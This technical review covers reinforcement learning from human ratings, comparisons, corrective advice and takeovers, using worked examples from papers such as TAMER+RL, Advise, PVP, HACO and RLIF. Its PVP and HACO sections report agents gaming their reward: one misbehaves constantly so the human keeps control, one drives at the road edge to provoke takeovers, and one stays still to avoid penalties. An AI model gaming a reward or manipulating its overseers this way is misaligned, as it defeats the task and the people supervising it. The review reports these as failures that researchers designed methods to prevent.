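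Researchers began returning to critics in 2025, and some have studied why critics worked badly before. Shan and colleagues trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed language model would solve a problem from a given point. The larger critics were hardly more accurate, and the results varied sharply with the random seed. A critic that reasoned in writing before giving its estimate was more accurate and led to better mathematical performance than PPO or methods without a critic. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that ordinary critics can distinguish between responses but miss changes in value within a response. If a critic's estimate hardly changes from token to token, the TD errors before the last one are close to zero, so they can't show which step went wrong.

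Critics seem most useful when each attempt is long or expensive. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brought back a critic to train agents from one attempt per task and reported better results than an improved version of GRPO. *Li²SAO* (2026) found that a critic helped assign credit over long sequences of tool use but added little when the model gave a single answer.

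Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 runs with different batch sizes. For agents working in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 percentage points with batches of 128 or 512 attempts, but the two were level at 2,048. PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time. At 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation. Larger batches average out the noise in GRPO's estimates but don't remove the bias of PPO's critic. The rewards came from correct answers, hidden tests and simulators, so the runs show when critics help in general but don't test critics with a reward learned from people.

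### Choosing which behaviours to compare

People can compare only behaviours they see, so exploration also determines what the agent can learn about their preferences. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of behaviours on which the models disagreed most. Choosing pairs this way made performance worse on some tasks.

*Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) used the disagreement between reward models to guide the agent as well. Its method, RUNE, trains three reward models and gives the agent their average prediction plus a bonus proportional to the standard deviation. Suppose the models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for one action, and all predict 0.6 for another. The first action has a lower average, 0.5, but a standard deviation of 0.3. With a bonus weight of 0.5,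 the first action's total reward is 0.65, so the agent prefers it to the second, which gets 0.6. The weight shrinks during training, so the agent first looks for behaviour that people haven't judged clearly and later concentrates on what they seem to prefer.

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on simulated robot-arm tasks, with a program making the choices. With 10,000 comparisons, RUNE raised the success rate for sweeping an object into a hole from 80% to 100%. With 5,000 comparisons, it raised the rate for unlocking a door from 66% to 80%, but results varied so much between the five runs that this difference may be due to chance.

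Seeking uncertainty can also fail, because a comparison may not reduce the uncertainty that matters. Li and Yan proved this for VPO, an algorithm that estimates the value of uncertain responses optimistically. VPO measures uncertainty relative to a fixed benchmark but draws both responses in each comparison from its current policy. Suppose there are three possible responses, worth 1, 0 and 0, and the best one is the benchmark. If the first comparison leaves out the benchmark, how the two poor responses compare with it remains uncertain. VPO's optimism then favours the poor responses, so it keeps comparing them with each other and gains no information about the benchmark. Li and Yan show that, with a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the best achievable objective for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as β shrinks. With a maximum reward of 1 and β =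 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Including a response from a fixed reference model in every comparison doesn't solve the problem, because that response may be too poor to tell us much. Suppose two good responses are worth 10 and 8, and the reference model nearly always gives one worth 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both good responses beat it more than 99.9% of the time, so people's choices hardly show which of the two is better. If people compared the two good responses directly, they would pick the better one 88% of the time.

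Li and Yan address this by comparing a response from the latest policy with one from the policy before it, and by measuring uncertainty relative to the latest policy instead of a fixed benchmark. Comparisons then target the uncertainty that led to the latest change, and the opponent improves along with the policy. Li and Yan prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T to the power (β+1)/(β+2). For β = 0.1 this is about T^0.52, so the average shortfall per round falls towards zero. The proof covers a fixed list of responses with no prompts. Its bound grows with the square of the number of responses, so it gives no useful guarantee for a language model, which can write an enormous number of them.

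## Ratings added to an agent that still learns from TD errors

A TAMER agent cannot detect its trainer's mistakes. If the task also has a reward, learning from that reward can correct those mistakes, and the ratings can guide the agent's exploration before it has found much reward. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, expected the combination to help most when useful reward comes only after much exploration, when mediocre solutions are hard to escape, or when the reward is noisy.

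They called their approach TAMER+RL. A person first trains a TAMER agent, which produces a model Ĥ(s,a) that predicts the person's rating of each action. A new agent then learns from the task's reward with Sarsa, whose TD error uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes:

δ = r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

The designer decides where in this process to add the predicted rating and how much weight, β, to give it.

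### Four ways to use a predicted rating

Knox and Stone tried eight techniques, and four of them worked well enough for a second study:

- Reward shaping adds βĤ(s,a) to the reward, so the rating enters the TD error.
- Q augmentation adds βĤ(s,a) to Q everywhere, both when the agent chooses an action and when it computes the TD error.
- Action biasing adds βĤ(s,a) to Q only when the agent chooses an action.
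- Control sharing takes the action with the highest predicted rating with probability β, and otherwise lets the agent choose as usual.

Suppose the agent values going left at 4 and going right at 3, the predicted ratings are −0.5 and 1, and β is 1. With action biasing, the scores become 3.5 and 4, so the agent goes right immediately. It still updates the value of going right from the task's reward alone. If the trainer was wrong and that value drops below 2.5, the agent goes left again.

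With reward shaping, the agent keeps going left, because 4 is still more than 3. It receives the extra 1 only when it happens to try going right. The bonus then raises the value of going right and, through bootstrapping, the values of earlier states, so the agent's values no longer measure the task's reward alone.

To limit the effect of a trainer's mistakes, Knox and Stone reduced β after each episode for every technique in this list except Q augmentation. In the first study they multiplied it by 0.98, which leaves 13% of the original weight after 100 episodes.

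### Mountain Car and cart pole

The first study used Mountain Car and rating models from two of the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on it, one typical and one the best of the 19. Action biasing earned the most reward over 500 episodes with both models. Most of the combinations that finished ahead of Sarsa also beat Sarsa's performance after 1,000 episodes. But some ways of using the ratings did harm. When Knox and Stone gave the agent the predicted rating as an extra input, it performed worse than Sarsa alone.

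The agent's starting values also mattered. Sarsa alone did best when all values started at 0, which encourages exploration because it is optimistic in a task where every step gives a reward of −1. But this works against a trainer, because when the ratings steer the agent to a good action, that action's value might fall to −20 while the untried actions stay at 0 and so look better. When Knox and Stone started all values at about −120, roughly the return of a good policy, almost every combination improved.

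*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) adds a second task, cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. The paper compares each technique with Sarsa alone and with the TAMER agent alone, both over the whole run and at its end.

| Technique | What the rating changes | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
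|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Choice of action | Better than both, over the run and at the end | Better than both, over the run and at the end |
| Control sharing | Choice of action | Better than both, over the run and at the end | Better than both, over the run and at the end |
| Q augmentation | Choice of action and TD error | Better than Sarsa throughout, but better than TAMER only at the end | Better than both, but significantly worse than action biasing and control sharing |
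| Reward shaping | TD error | Better than Sarsa throughout, but better than TAMER only at the end | No significant difference from Sarsa |

These results are for the best β that Knox and Stone found for each technique, but the ranking was similar when they varied β. They concluded that a technique did better the more directly it affected the choice of action, and worse the more it changed the update. Reward shaping, which researchers usually justify as a guide to exploration, guides it only by altering the agent's values. Action biasing and control sharing guide exploration directly and leave the agent to learn accurate values from experience.

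Action biasing influences the agent's choice of action more gently than control sharing does. Knox and Stone point out in *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2011) that ratings give the relative merits of actions, so action biasing can nudge the agent, whereas with a demonstration either the person or the agent chooses. Action biasing earned significantly more reward than control sharing in the first study, but in the later one neither was clearly better.

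The evidence comes from two small tasks and three rating models, and one of the researchers supplied the ratings for cart pole. All three models came from training TAMER agents, which use ratings only to rank the actions in a state. Ratings given to TAMER agents may suit action biasing better than ratings given to a different kind of agent.

### Letting the trainer step in at any time

In these experiments, the person finished training before the agent began to learn from reward. Knox and Stone also built a version in which the trainer can give feedback at any time. A single shrinking β doesn't work here, because the trainer may want to correct one part of the task late in learning. So the program sets β separately for each situation, according to how recently the trainer gave feedback in similar ones.

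It does this with a trace for each feature that describes the state. The trace rises towards 1 when the feature is active during training and fades when the trainer is not training. Suppose one active feature has a strength of 0.8 and a trace of 1, and another has a strength of 0.2 and a trace of 0.5. The average of the traces, weighted by strength, is 0.9, so β is 90% of its maximum. In parts of the task where the trainer has never given feedback, β is close to 0 and the agent relies on what it has learned from reward.

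Both action biasing and control sharing earned more reward than Sarsa in this setting. Knox and Stone also asked whether a trainer who arrives late should discard what the agent has learned and start again. They compared agents over the same number of episodes after human training began. The agents that had already learned from reward did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the other. One of the authors did all the training, and each condition had only three runs, so the results show that the method can work but not how reliably.

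### When added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Fading out an added reward limits its effect, but another approach is to choose a reward that cannot change the best policy even if it never fades. Ng, Harada and Russell described such rewards in 1999. The designer gives each state a number φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

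F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Over an episode, the discounted sum is

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, the sum is −φ(s₀). This depends on where the agent started but not on what it did, so the added reward cannot make one policy better than another.

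In the three-step corridor, the potential can be minus the number of steps left: −3, −2 and −1 for the squares, and 0 for the goal. With γ = 0.9, the three forward steps earn extra rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1, and stepping back from the middle square earns −0.7. Walking straight to the goal gives a discounted total of 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 3. Pacing forever between the first two squares also gives 3, so which is better depends on the task's own reward. With plain ratings, pacing earned more. The potential still helps the agent learn, because it rewards progress immediately.

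The same proof shows that no other fixed bonus is safe in every task. Trainers' ratings don't naturally meet this condition, because trainers rate actions, while a potential describes states. One of Knox and Stone's eight techniques used the highest predicted rating in each state as that state's potential, and it had the least effect of the eight. They suggest that ratings show which action is better in a given state but give little information about which state is better. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER.

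Wiewiora and co-workers extended potentials to pairs of states and actions in 2003. The added reward becomes γφ(s′,a′) − φ(s,a), and the agent adds φ to its values when it chooses an action. Q augmentation does almost exactly this. Replacing Q with Q + βĤ in Sarsa's TD error gives

δ = r + β[γĤ(s′,a′) − Ĥ(s,a)] + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

so the rating enters as a change in potential. If Q is a table and β is constant, the agent behaves exactly as if its values had started βĤ higher. The ratings therefore affect early choices, and experience gradually overwrites them. This is why a designer can leave β constant in Q augmentation, even though the same would be risky in ordinary reward shaping.

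In simulations by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (*Policy Shaping*, 2013), adding infrequent or inconsistent ratings to the reward could trap agents in endless loops. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until a ghost approached. In a small version of Frogger, where winning was worth 500 points, the researchers had to limit each rating to 1 point.

### Advise: a rating as evidence

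Reward shaping and action biasing both require the designer to decide how many points of reward a "well done" is worth. Griffith and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Advise, which treats each rating as evidence about whether the action was the right one. Let C be the probability that a label of "right" or "wrong" is accurate, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is then

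C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, this is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. The formula applies Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. At C = 0.8, a "right" label is four times as likely for a right action as for a wrong one, so each one multiplies the odds by 4, and two make them 16 to 1. With C = 0.55, the same two labels give a probability of only 0.60. At C = 0.5, the labels are no better than coin flips, and the probability stays at 0.5.

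The agent also learns from the task's reward. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate. The agent samples from these ranges to estimate how likely each action is to be the best. Advise multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the feedback and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an agent's own estimates give two actions probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The first action has two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, and the second has no labels. Because Advise assumes that only one action is right, praise for the first also counts against the second, and the feedback probabilities are 0.94 and 0.06. Multiplying each by the agent's own probability gives 0.282 and 0.042, so the agent takes the first action 87% of the time. If later rewards reduce the agent's own probability for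 the first action to 0.01, the agent takes that action only about 14% of the time. The trainer therefore has the most influence while the agent is uncertain, and the designer doesn't need to set a schedule for reducing that influence.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer in Pac-Man on a grid of 25 squares and Frogger on a grid of 16. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is Bayesian Q-learning without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible reward over 300 episodes. When the trainer labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man, compared with 0.58 for action biasing, 0.54 for reward shaping and 0.34 for control sharing. In Frogger, Advise scored 0.45 and the best of the others scored 0.16. When the trainer labelled half of the actions with 80% accuracy, Advise still led in Frogger, with 0.22 compared with 0.09 for action biasing, but in Pac-Man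 it scored 0.13 and action biasing scored 0.25.

These comparisons give Advise an advantage. Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of C in every test, but they tuned the other methods for a perfect trainer and kept those settings when the feedback got worse. They argue that they couldn't have worked out the other methods' parameters from C. In a larger version of Frogger, those methods had almost no effect with the old settings, while Advise still helped. But Advise lost most of its benefit when it assumed an accuracy of 0.55 and the true accuracy was 0.8.

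The formula also assumes that the trainer knows the right action and that mistakes are random. A trainer with a settled but wrong opinion violates both assumptions. If they call a mediocre action "right" ten times, the odds in its favour reach about a million to one at C = 0.8. The agent's own learning can override these ratings only if it favours another action by even greater odds. Such errors are likely because people tend to praise adequate actions.

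*Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) models praise more realistically, though for agents that learn without a task reward. In this model, the chance of praise falls gradually as an action moves away from the one the trainer prefers. An action one standard deviation away still gets praise 61% as often as the preferred one, so the algorithm doesn't treat that praise as a sign that the action is the best available.

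### Advise with a neural network

Advise counts labels separately for each state, so a label has no effect in a state the trainer has never seen. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, replaced the count with a neural network that predicts the probability, y, that an action is right. Their method, Deep Policy Shaping, trains the network to make the trainer's labels as probable as possible, allowing for mistakes. The probability of a "right" label is

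yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)

If C is 0.8 and the network gives an action a 100% chance of being right, the predicted chance of a "wrong" label is still 20%. One such label therefore doesn't cause a drastic correction, as it would if labels were assumed to be perfect and the predicted chance were zero. The program multiplies the network's output by the agent's own action probabilities, as Advise does. It also moves the output towards 0.5 over time, so the feedback gradually stops affecting the choice of action.

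Wei and colleagues tested Deep Policy Shaping on a simulated two-jointed arm that received a reward only when its tip was very close to a target. A trained agent supplied the labels. They averaged the results over 100 random parameter settings, because tuning parameters is impractical when every trial takes a person's time. With perfect labels, Deep Policy Shaping did 16% better than a deep Q-learning agent (DQN) without feedback, and 11% better than DQN-TAMER, which combines predicted ratings with deep Q-learning. At 75% accuracy, the differences were not statistically significant. At 60%, Deep Policy Shaping did about as well as the agent without feedback, while DQN-TAMER did 6% worse. As in the tests of Advise, only Deep Policy Shaping received the true accuracy of the labels.

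### Saying which way to change an action

Ratings are less useful when actions are quantities, such as a steering angle. If a trainer says that 10 degrees was wrong, the program still has countless other angles to try. Corrective advice narrows the search by giving a direction, such as "further left". The trainer doesn't need to know the exact angle, but the program has to decide how much to change it.

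Scholten, Wout and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration*, base the size of the correction on the agent's uncertainty. Their method, Predictive Probabilistic Merging of Policies (PPMP), uses a policy network with ten outputs that each propose an action. The more the proposals differ, the more uncertain the agent is and the larger the correction, which varies from one quarter to three quarters of the full range of actions. The minimum is based on the assumption that people don't correct errors smaller than an eighth of the range. If the best action is at least that far away in the direction the person gives, a correction of one quarter can't leave the agent further from it than before.

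The agent carries out the corrected action, and an actor-critic algorithm called DDPG learns from the reward that follows. Its TD error has no term for the person's advice. A separate network learns to predict corrected actions, so the agent can reuse advice when the person is silent. Once the critic has had some training, it compares the predicted action with the policy's own, and the agent takes whichever has the higher value, so the predictions lose influence when the policy becomes better than the advice.

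In three simulated control tasks, PPMP learned faster and performed better than both DDPG and D-COACH, a method that learns only from corrective advice and is unrelated to MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH. D-COACH failed when more than 10% of the advice was wrong, but PPMP's final performance barely dropped. In another test, the simulated adviser knew how to fly a lunar lander but not how to land it. PPMP learned to land from the reward, which shows that the agent can outperform its adviser. Three people also trained agents in a total of 12 runs, with similar results. Performance sometimes dropped in Mountain Car, perhaps because participants stopped helping after an early success.

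In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) measured how much more information an agent gets from a direction than from a rating. They trained a network to predict the direction in which an action should change, then used it to adjust the agent's proposed action repeatedly until the changes became small. They applied this guidance in every other episode so that the agent also explored on its own.

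In simulated billiards, 500 to 1,000 labels reduced the number of training steps by about a third, and the same gain took five times as many ratings. The discount factor in this task was 0, so the agent learned only from the immediate result of each shot. In the second task, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal without collisions and got no reward for partial progress. The agent learned almost nothing from reward alone, but it could start learning with 350 to 500 labels, or with almost ten times as many ratings. Demonstrations took only 50 to 100 labels, probably because just walking towards the goal worked well. Programs supplied the labels in these comparisons. The researchers also labelled 500 actions themselves in less than 40 minutes, and the resulting policy guided a real robot through obstacle courses.

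### Human Guided Exploration

When human feedback affects only the choice of action, a person's mistakes still affect the data, but the agent learns from that data using the reward. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) applies the same separation to comparisons. In its method, Human Guided Exploration, people say which of two situations a robot has already reached is closer to the goal. These comparisons only determine where the robot explores next, whereas previous work had turned comparisons into a reward for the agent to maximise.

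A network uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each situation's distance to the goal from the answers. The program then picks a situation to return to, usually one with a short estimated distance. For example, if the chance of picking a situation is proportional to e^(−distance) and the three available situations have distances of 1, 2 and 4, the program picks them about 71%, 26% and 4% of the time. The robot goes back to the chosen situation and explores at random from there. Because the choice is random, the robot can still explore in other directions when a comparison is mistaken.

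The policy learns without comparisons, a reward function or TD errors. Suppose the robot tries to put a cup on a shelf but leaves it on the table. The program labels the attempt as a success at putting the cup on the table, and trains the policy to imitate the actions that led there. Repeating this for every situation the robot reaches produces a policy that takes a goal as input.

Torne and colleagues argue that wrong feedback can slow exploration but can't bias the policy, because the policy never learns from it directly. More than a hundred people without special training gave comparisons through a website, and the method also trained real robots. But the policy can only learn to reach situations that appear in its data. If people keep sending the robot the wrong way, it rarely approaches the goal, and a correct learning rule won't help it get there. Imitation can also preserve detours,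 since a roundabout route still counts as an example of how to reach where it ended.

### Continuous ratings as dense reward

Researchers continued to use ratings as added reward after Knox and Stone's results. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) had people label actions and states in recorded play as good or bad, and trained several networks to predict the labels. The agent gets a bonus of 1 when it takes the action that the networks predict is best, provided that their predictions agree closely enough. Requiring agreement keeps unreliable predictions out of the reward when the agent encounters unfamiliar images. The method scored about 180 in Atari Bowling, compared with about 150 for a human expert, and matched the expert in Skiing.

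GUIDE collects ratings while the agent acts. A trainer moves a mouse pointer over a scale to show how well the agent is doing, which gives a rating at every step without any button presses. Zhang, Ji and colleagues, in *GUIDE* (2024), assume a constant reaction delay, match each rating to the earlier action, and add it to the task's reward:

r = rating + task reward

Any standard algorithm can then compute TD errors from the sum of the task reward and the rating. In one task, the agent searches a maze for treasure and receives 10 points for finding it and −1 for each step. During an unsuccessful search, the task reward is the same whether the agent explores a new corridor or returns to an old one, but the ratings can distinguish the two.

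In GUIDE, the trainer gives ratings for ten minutes while a second network learns to predict them from the state and action. That network then replaces the trainer for another ten minutes. Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no experience of the algorithms or tasks, so this is much stronger evidence about ordinary trainers than studies in which the authors did the training. GUIDE increased the success rate by up to 30% over the same kind of reinforcement learning without human feedback. Zhang and colleagues also compared it with a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous actions and, in the two maze tasks, with a dense reward written by experts.

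This success doesn't contradict the case for action biasing, because the study didn't compare the two methods. The added ratings may also change which policy is best. In the treasure task, a rating of +1 would cancel the penalty for a step, so a generous trainer could remove most of the agent's reason to hurry. A 15-second limit on each episode keeps the agent from collecting praise indefinitely.

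Another difficulty is that the learned rater's training assumes a person gives the same rating to the same action in the same state, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people's criteria often change during training. Suppose a trainer rates exploring at 0.8 and standing still at 0.2 in the first minute, but has become stricter by the ninth and gives them 0.1 and −0.5. A network trained on the raw numbers learns to rate standing still in a situation from the first minute above exploring in one from the ninth.

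Pref-GUIDE avoids this because it compares only ratings given close together in time, so the agent learns from both minutes that exploring is better than standing still. The conversion discards the size of the difference, so 0.8 against 0.2 counts the same as 0.8 against 0.7. It also can't correct for a trainer who consistently prefers the wrong behaviour, so the agent still depends on the task's reward for that.

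## Takeovers that mark state-action pairs as good or bad

A driving agent that receives a low rating learns that its steering was wrong, but not what to do instead. If a person takes the wheel, the agent learns both. The agent proposed action a_n and the person carried out a_h in the same state, so the person evidently prefers a_h there. If the person doesn't take over, the agent can assume its driving was acceptable, provided the person was paying attention.

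A takeover doesn't show whether the person's action was the best one, how much better it was than the agent's, or which earlier action caused the trouble. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has done better than the agent would have, but a good driver would have slowed down sooner.

The simplest approach is imitation. HG-DAgger, a common baseline, trains the policy to copy what people did during takeovers, including their mistakes, and ignores everything the agent did on its own. Reinforcement learning can use both the human's and the agent's actions, but the designer has to decide whether a takeover should change the agent's value estimates, its reward, its policy or only its data.

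### Proxy Value Propagation

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, write the person's preference directly into the critic. Their method, PVP, fits the value of the person's action to +1 and the value of the rejected action to −1 by reducing the loss

[Q(s,a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s,a_n) + 1]²

This covers only the states in which the person was in control. For all other states, PVP uses the Q-learning error with the reward removed:

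δ = γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

If the person takes over at a junction and turns left, turning left there has a value of 1. With γ = 0.9, the step that brought the car to the junction has a target of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the step before that has a target of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. These values show how soon the agent can reach a situation in which it knows what the person would do. They aren't forecasts of a score, because the agent never receives one.

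The −1 doesn't spread in the same way. Once the agent has learned to prefer the person's action at the junction, the target for the previous step uses that action's value, not the rejected action's. The −1 therefore discourages the rejected action only in that state and, because the critic is a neural network, in similar states.

It might seem simpler to give the agent a reward of +1 for each of the person's actions and −1 for each rejected one. But a TD error needs the state that followed the action, and the rejected action never ran, so there is nowhere to put the −1. That leaves only the +1. If the person drives for ten steps, these rewards are worth

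1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹ ≈ 6.5

at the start of the takeover, while an agent that drives perfectly on its own earns nothing. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the agent learned to misbehave all the time so that the person would stay in control, and no amount of help taught it to drive. With fixed labels, a step that leads to a takeover can't be worth more than 0.9, however long the person drives. It does still get that 0.9, even if it was the mistake that made the takeover necessary.

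The main test used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 50 road scenes for training and 50 others for testing. After 40,000 training steps, 37% of them driven by a person, PVP agents reached their destination in 86% of test runs. SAC, an actor-critic algorithm that learned from a programmed reward, reached 82% after a million steps. It crashed about 2,760 times in training, compared with 77 for PVP. When Peng and colleagues switched off the TD error, so that the labels no longer spread, PVP's success rate fell to 22%.

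In another simulator, CARLA, PVP succeeded in 73% of runs and HG-DAgger in 47%. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP learned the driving task in 16 minutes of training, and people supplied 1,200 of the 20,000 steps.

PVP also draws half of each training batch from the person's driving, so that a few seconds of demonstration don't get lost among thousands of the agent's own steps. Without this balance, success in CARLA fell to 33%. Adding randomness to the agent's actions reduced success to 20%, and participants complained that the car oscillated and was hard to correct. The study recruited five students, who first had to complete at least ten successful runs in each environment. Peng and colleagues reported each method's best checkpoint and ran the competing takeover methods fewer times than PVP, so the size of PVP's lead is uncertain.

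PVP assumes that people always demonstrate what they want and never stop watching. Peng and colleagues derive a limit on the harm from lapses during training. Suppose that in 1% of steps the agent does something the person doesn't want and the person fails to step in, and 2% of the person's own actions are wrong. If the person drives 37% of the time, the share of unwanted actions is at most 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.37, or about 1.7%. The limit applies only to training, not to how the agent drives alone afterwards.

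### HACO and the agent that drove off the road

PVP builds on an earlier method called HACO, from Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*. HACO also trains a critic without reward, but at each takeover it only lowers the difference

Q(s,a_n) − Q(s,a_h)

This term gives a lower loss for a gap of 200 between the two values than for a gap of 2, so nothing in it stops the values from growing. Multiplying out PVP's loss gives twice the same difference, plus the squares of both values, and the squares keep the values small. When Peng and colleagues removed the squares, PVP's success rate in CARLA fell from 73% to 27%.

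HACO's critic estimates the value of the agent and the person driving together, so an agent trained only to maximize that estimate can score higher by keeping the person involved. In one run, the agent drove straight at the edge of the road, where the person would have to take over, and it failed every test without a person.

HACO therefore adds a cost at the first step of each takeover and trains a second critic to predict the discounted sum of future costs. The policy maximises the first critic's value minus the second's, plus a bonus for varied actions. The cost is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the agent's action and the person's, which is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. If the agent steers fully right and the person fully left, both at full acceleration, the cost is 1.

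The cosine allows for people's slow reactions. By the time a person takes over, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, in which case its action resembles the person's and the penalty is small. When Li and colleagues replaced the cosine with a constant penalty of 1, the agent learned to stay at its starting point, where nobody had a reason to take over.

Agents trained with the full method succeeded in 83% of MetaDrive test runs after 30,000 steps, with the person driving for 28% of those steps. But when Peng and colleagues tested HACO in MetaDrive, it succeeded in only 14% of runs with a keyboard and 36% with a steering wheel. The two papers share three authors, so unfamiliarity with HACO is unlikely to explain the difference. Each of HACO's original experiments involved one person, and success fell to 40% when people took over less often but for longer. Comparisons between takeover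 methods may therefore depend as much on the person's habits as on the algorithm.

### RLIF: the takeover as punishment

A person may notice a mistake without knowing how to correct it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains the agent on when people take over, without assuming that their actions are correct. The agent receives a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, and an ordinary actor-critic algorithm learns from these rewards. If a car reaches a situation where a takeover two steps later is unavoidable, TD learning lowers the value of entering that situation, so the agent learns to slow down early even if the person only ever brakes at the last moment.

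RLIF assumes that people are more likely to take over when the agent's action is bad. To test this, Luo, Dong and colleagues simulated a trainer that was better at judging actions than at performing the task. It took control with 95% probability when its own action was better than the agent's by a set margin, according to a separate value function, and with 5% probability otherwise. In one task, a robot hand had to turn a pen to a target position. With a trainer that could do this only about 10% of the time, RLIF succeeded in 64% of attempts and HG-DAgger in 29%. RLIF's success rate was 28% when the same trainer took over at random moments.

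The timing of takeovers mattered less for a simulated hopping robot. On a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score, RLIF averaged 109 with well-timed takeovers and 91 with random ones. The agents in these tests also started with some existing data and learned from the trainer's actions, so the −1 wasn't their only source of information.

RLIF learned to insert a peg with 100% success in 20 minutes and to unfold a cloth with 95% success, using a real robot and a human operator. These results suggest that the timing of the operator's takeovers was informative. If a person takes over out of boredom, or to demonstrate something new, RLIF penalizes the agent even though it did nothing wrong. The reward also doesn't measure progress toward a goal, so if people only step in to prevent accidents, standing still gets the maximum reward of 0, as it did for the HACO agent that never left its starting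 point.

Designers also have to choose where to apply the penalty. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, delays it until the operator has finished adjusting to the robot's position. *ROVE* reports that moving the penalty to the start of the takeover cut success on a whiteboard-erasing task from 65% to 50%, because the adjustment movements then counted as part of the recovery.

### HIL-SERL: the takeover as data

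HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), learns from takeovers with the usual TD error and adds no label or penalty. The robot gets a reward of 1 when an image classifier detects that it has completed the task, and 0 otherwise. The program keeps one store of demonstrations and another of the robot's experience, and puts the person's actions during takeovers in both. Each training batch draws equally from the two stores, so the critic trains on those actions disproportionately often. The method needs a reliable test of success, but the person's actions don't have to be good, because the reward determines their value.

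The robots learned tasks such as inserting a memory card, fitting a car dashboard and assembling a shelf. After one to two and a half hours of training on most tasks, and six on the hardest, they succeeded in all 100 test trials of each task. Imitation learning averaged a 50% success rate, with a similar amount of human help on most tasks. The robots also finished faster, in 5.4 seconds on average compared with 9.6 for imitation learning, because discounting makes an early success worth more.

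Takeovers were essential for some tasks. Training without them, even with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30, reduced success to 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task. Success at flipping an object in a pan stayed at 100%.

Yet Luo, Xu and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success, because these make the critic overestimate values. Suppose a robot knocks a plug out of line, and the operator takes 20 steps to realign and insert it. With γ = 0.99, passing the reward of 1 back through those steps gives the knock a value of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, although the robot could not have recovered on its own. Strictly, the TD target uses the value of the robot's own next action. But the critic's training data from that position mostly shows the operator succeeding, so it may value the robot's actions as if they would work too.

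Several newer methods try to stop a rescue from raising the value of the mistake that led to it. The method in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) checks whether the critic ranks the person's action above the robot's at the takeover. If the critic values the person's action at 0.5 and the robot's at 0.7, the ranking is wrong and the gap is 0.2. The method then lowers the TD targets for the steps that led to the takeover in proportion to this gap, with larger corrections for steps closer to the takeover.

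*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lowers the values of up to ten steps before each takeover, relative to an action learned from people's successful attempts. It also confines the policy to a region around actions people have taken, but lets it choose freely there. On five tasks with a real robot arm, ReF-HIL succeeded in 92–100% of 60 trials per task, while HIL-SERL succeeded in at most 17%. ReF-HIL reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes, so HIL-SERL's low scores may partly reflect a shorter training time than in its own tests.

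When Luo, Wang and colleagues removed the changes to the values, success at routing a cable fell from 95% to 47%. The restricted region helped on four tasks, but the robot did slightly better without it on the fifth, assembling gears.

### OHP-RL: pushing the policy directly

PVP and HACO change the policy only by changing the critic. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, argue that this can weaken or distort the person's preference when the task also has a reward. OHP-RL trains its critic on the task reward alone and adds a second term to the policy's loss. For each takeover, this term is

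β(s) × (distance from a to a_h − distance from a to a_n)

where a is the action the policy would choose now. Reducing it moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

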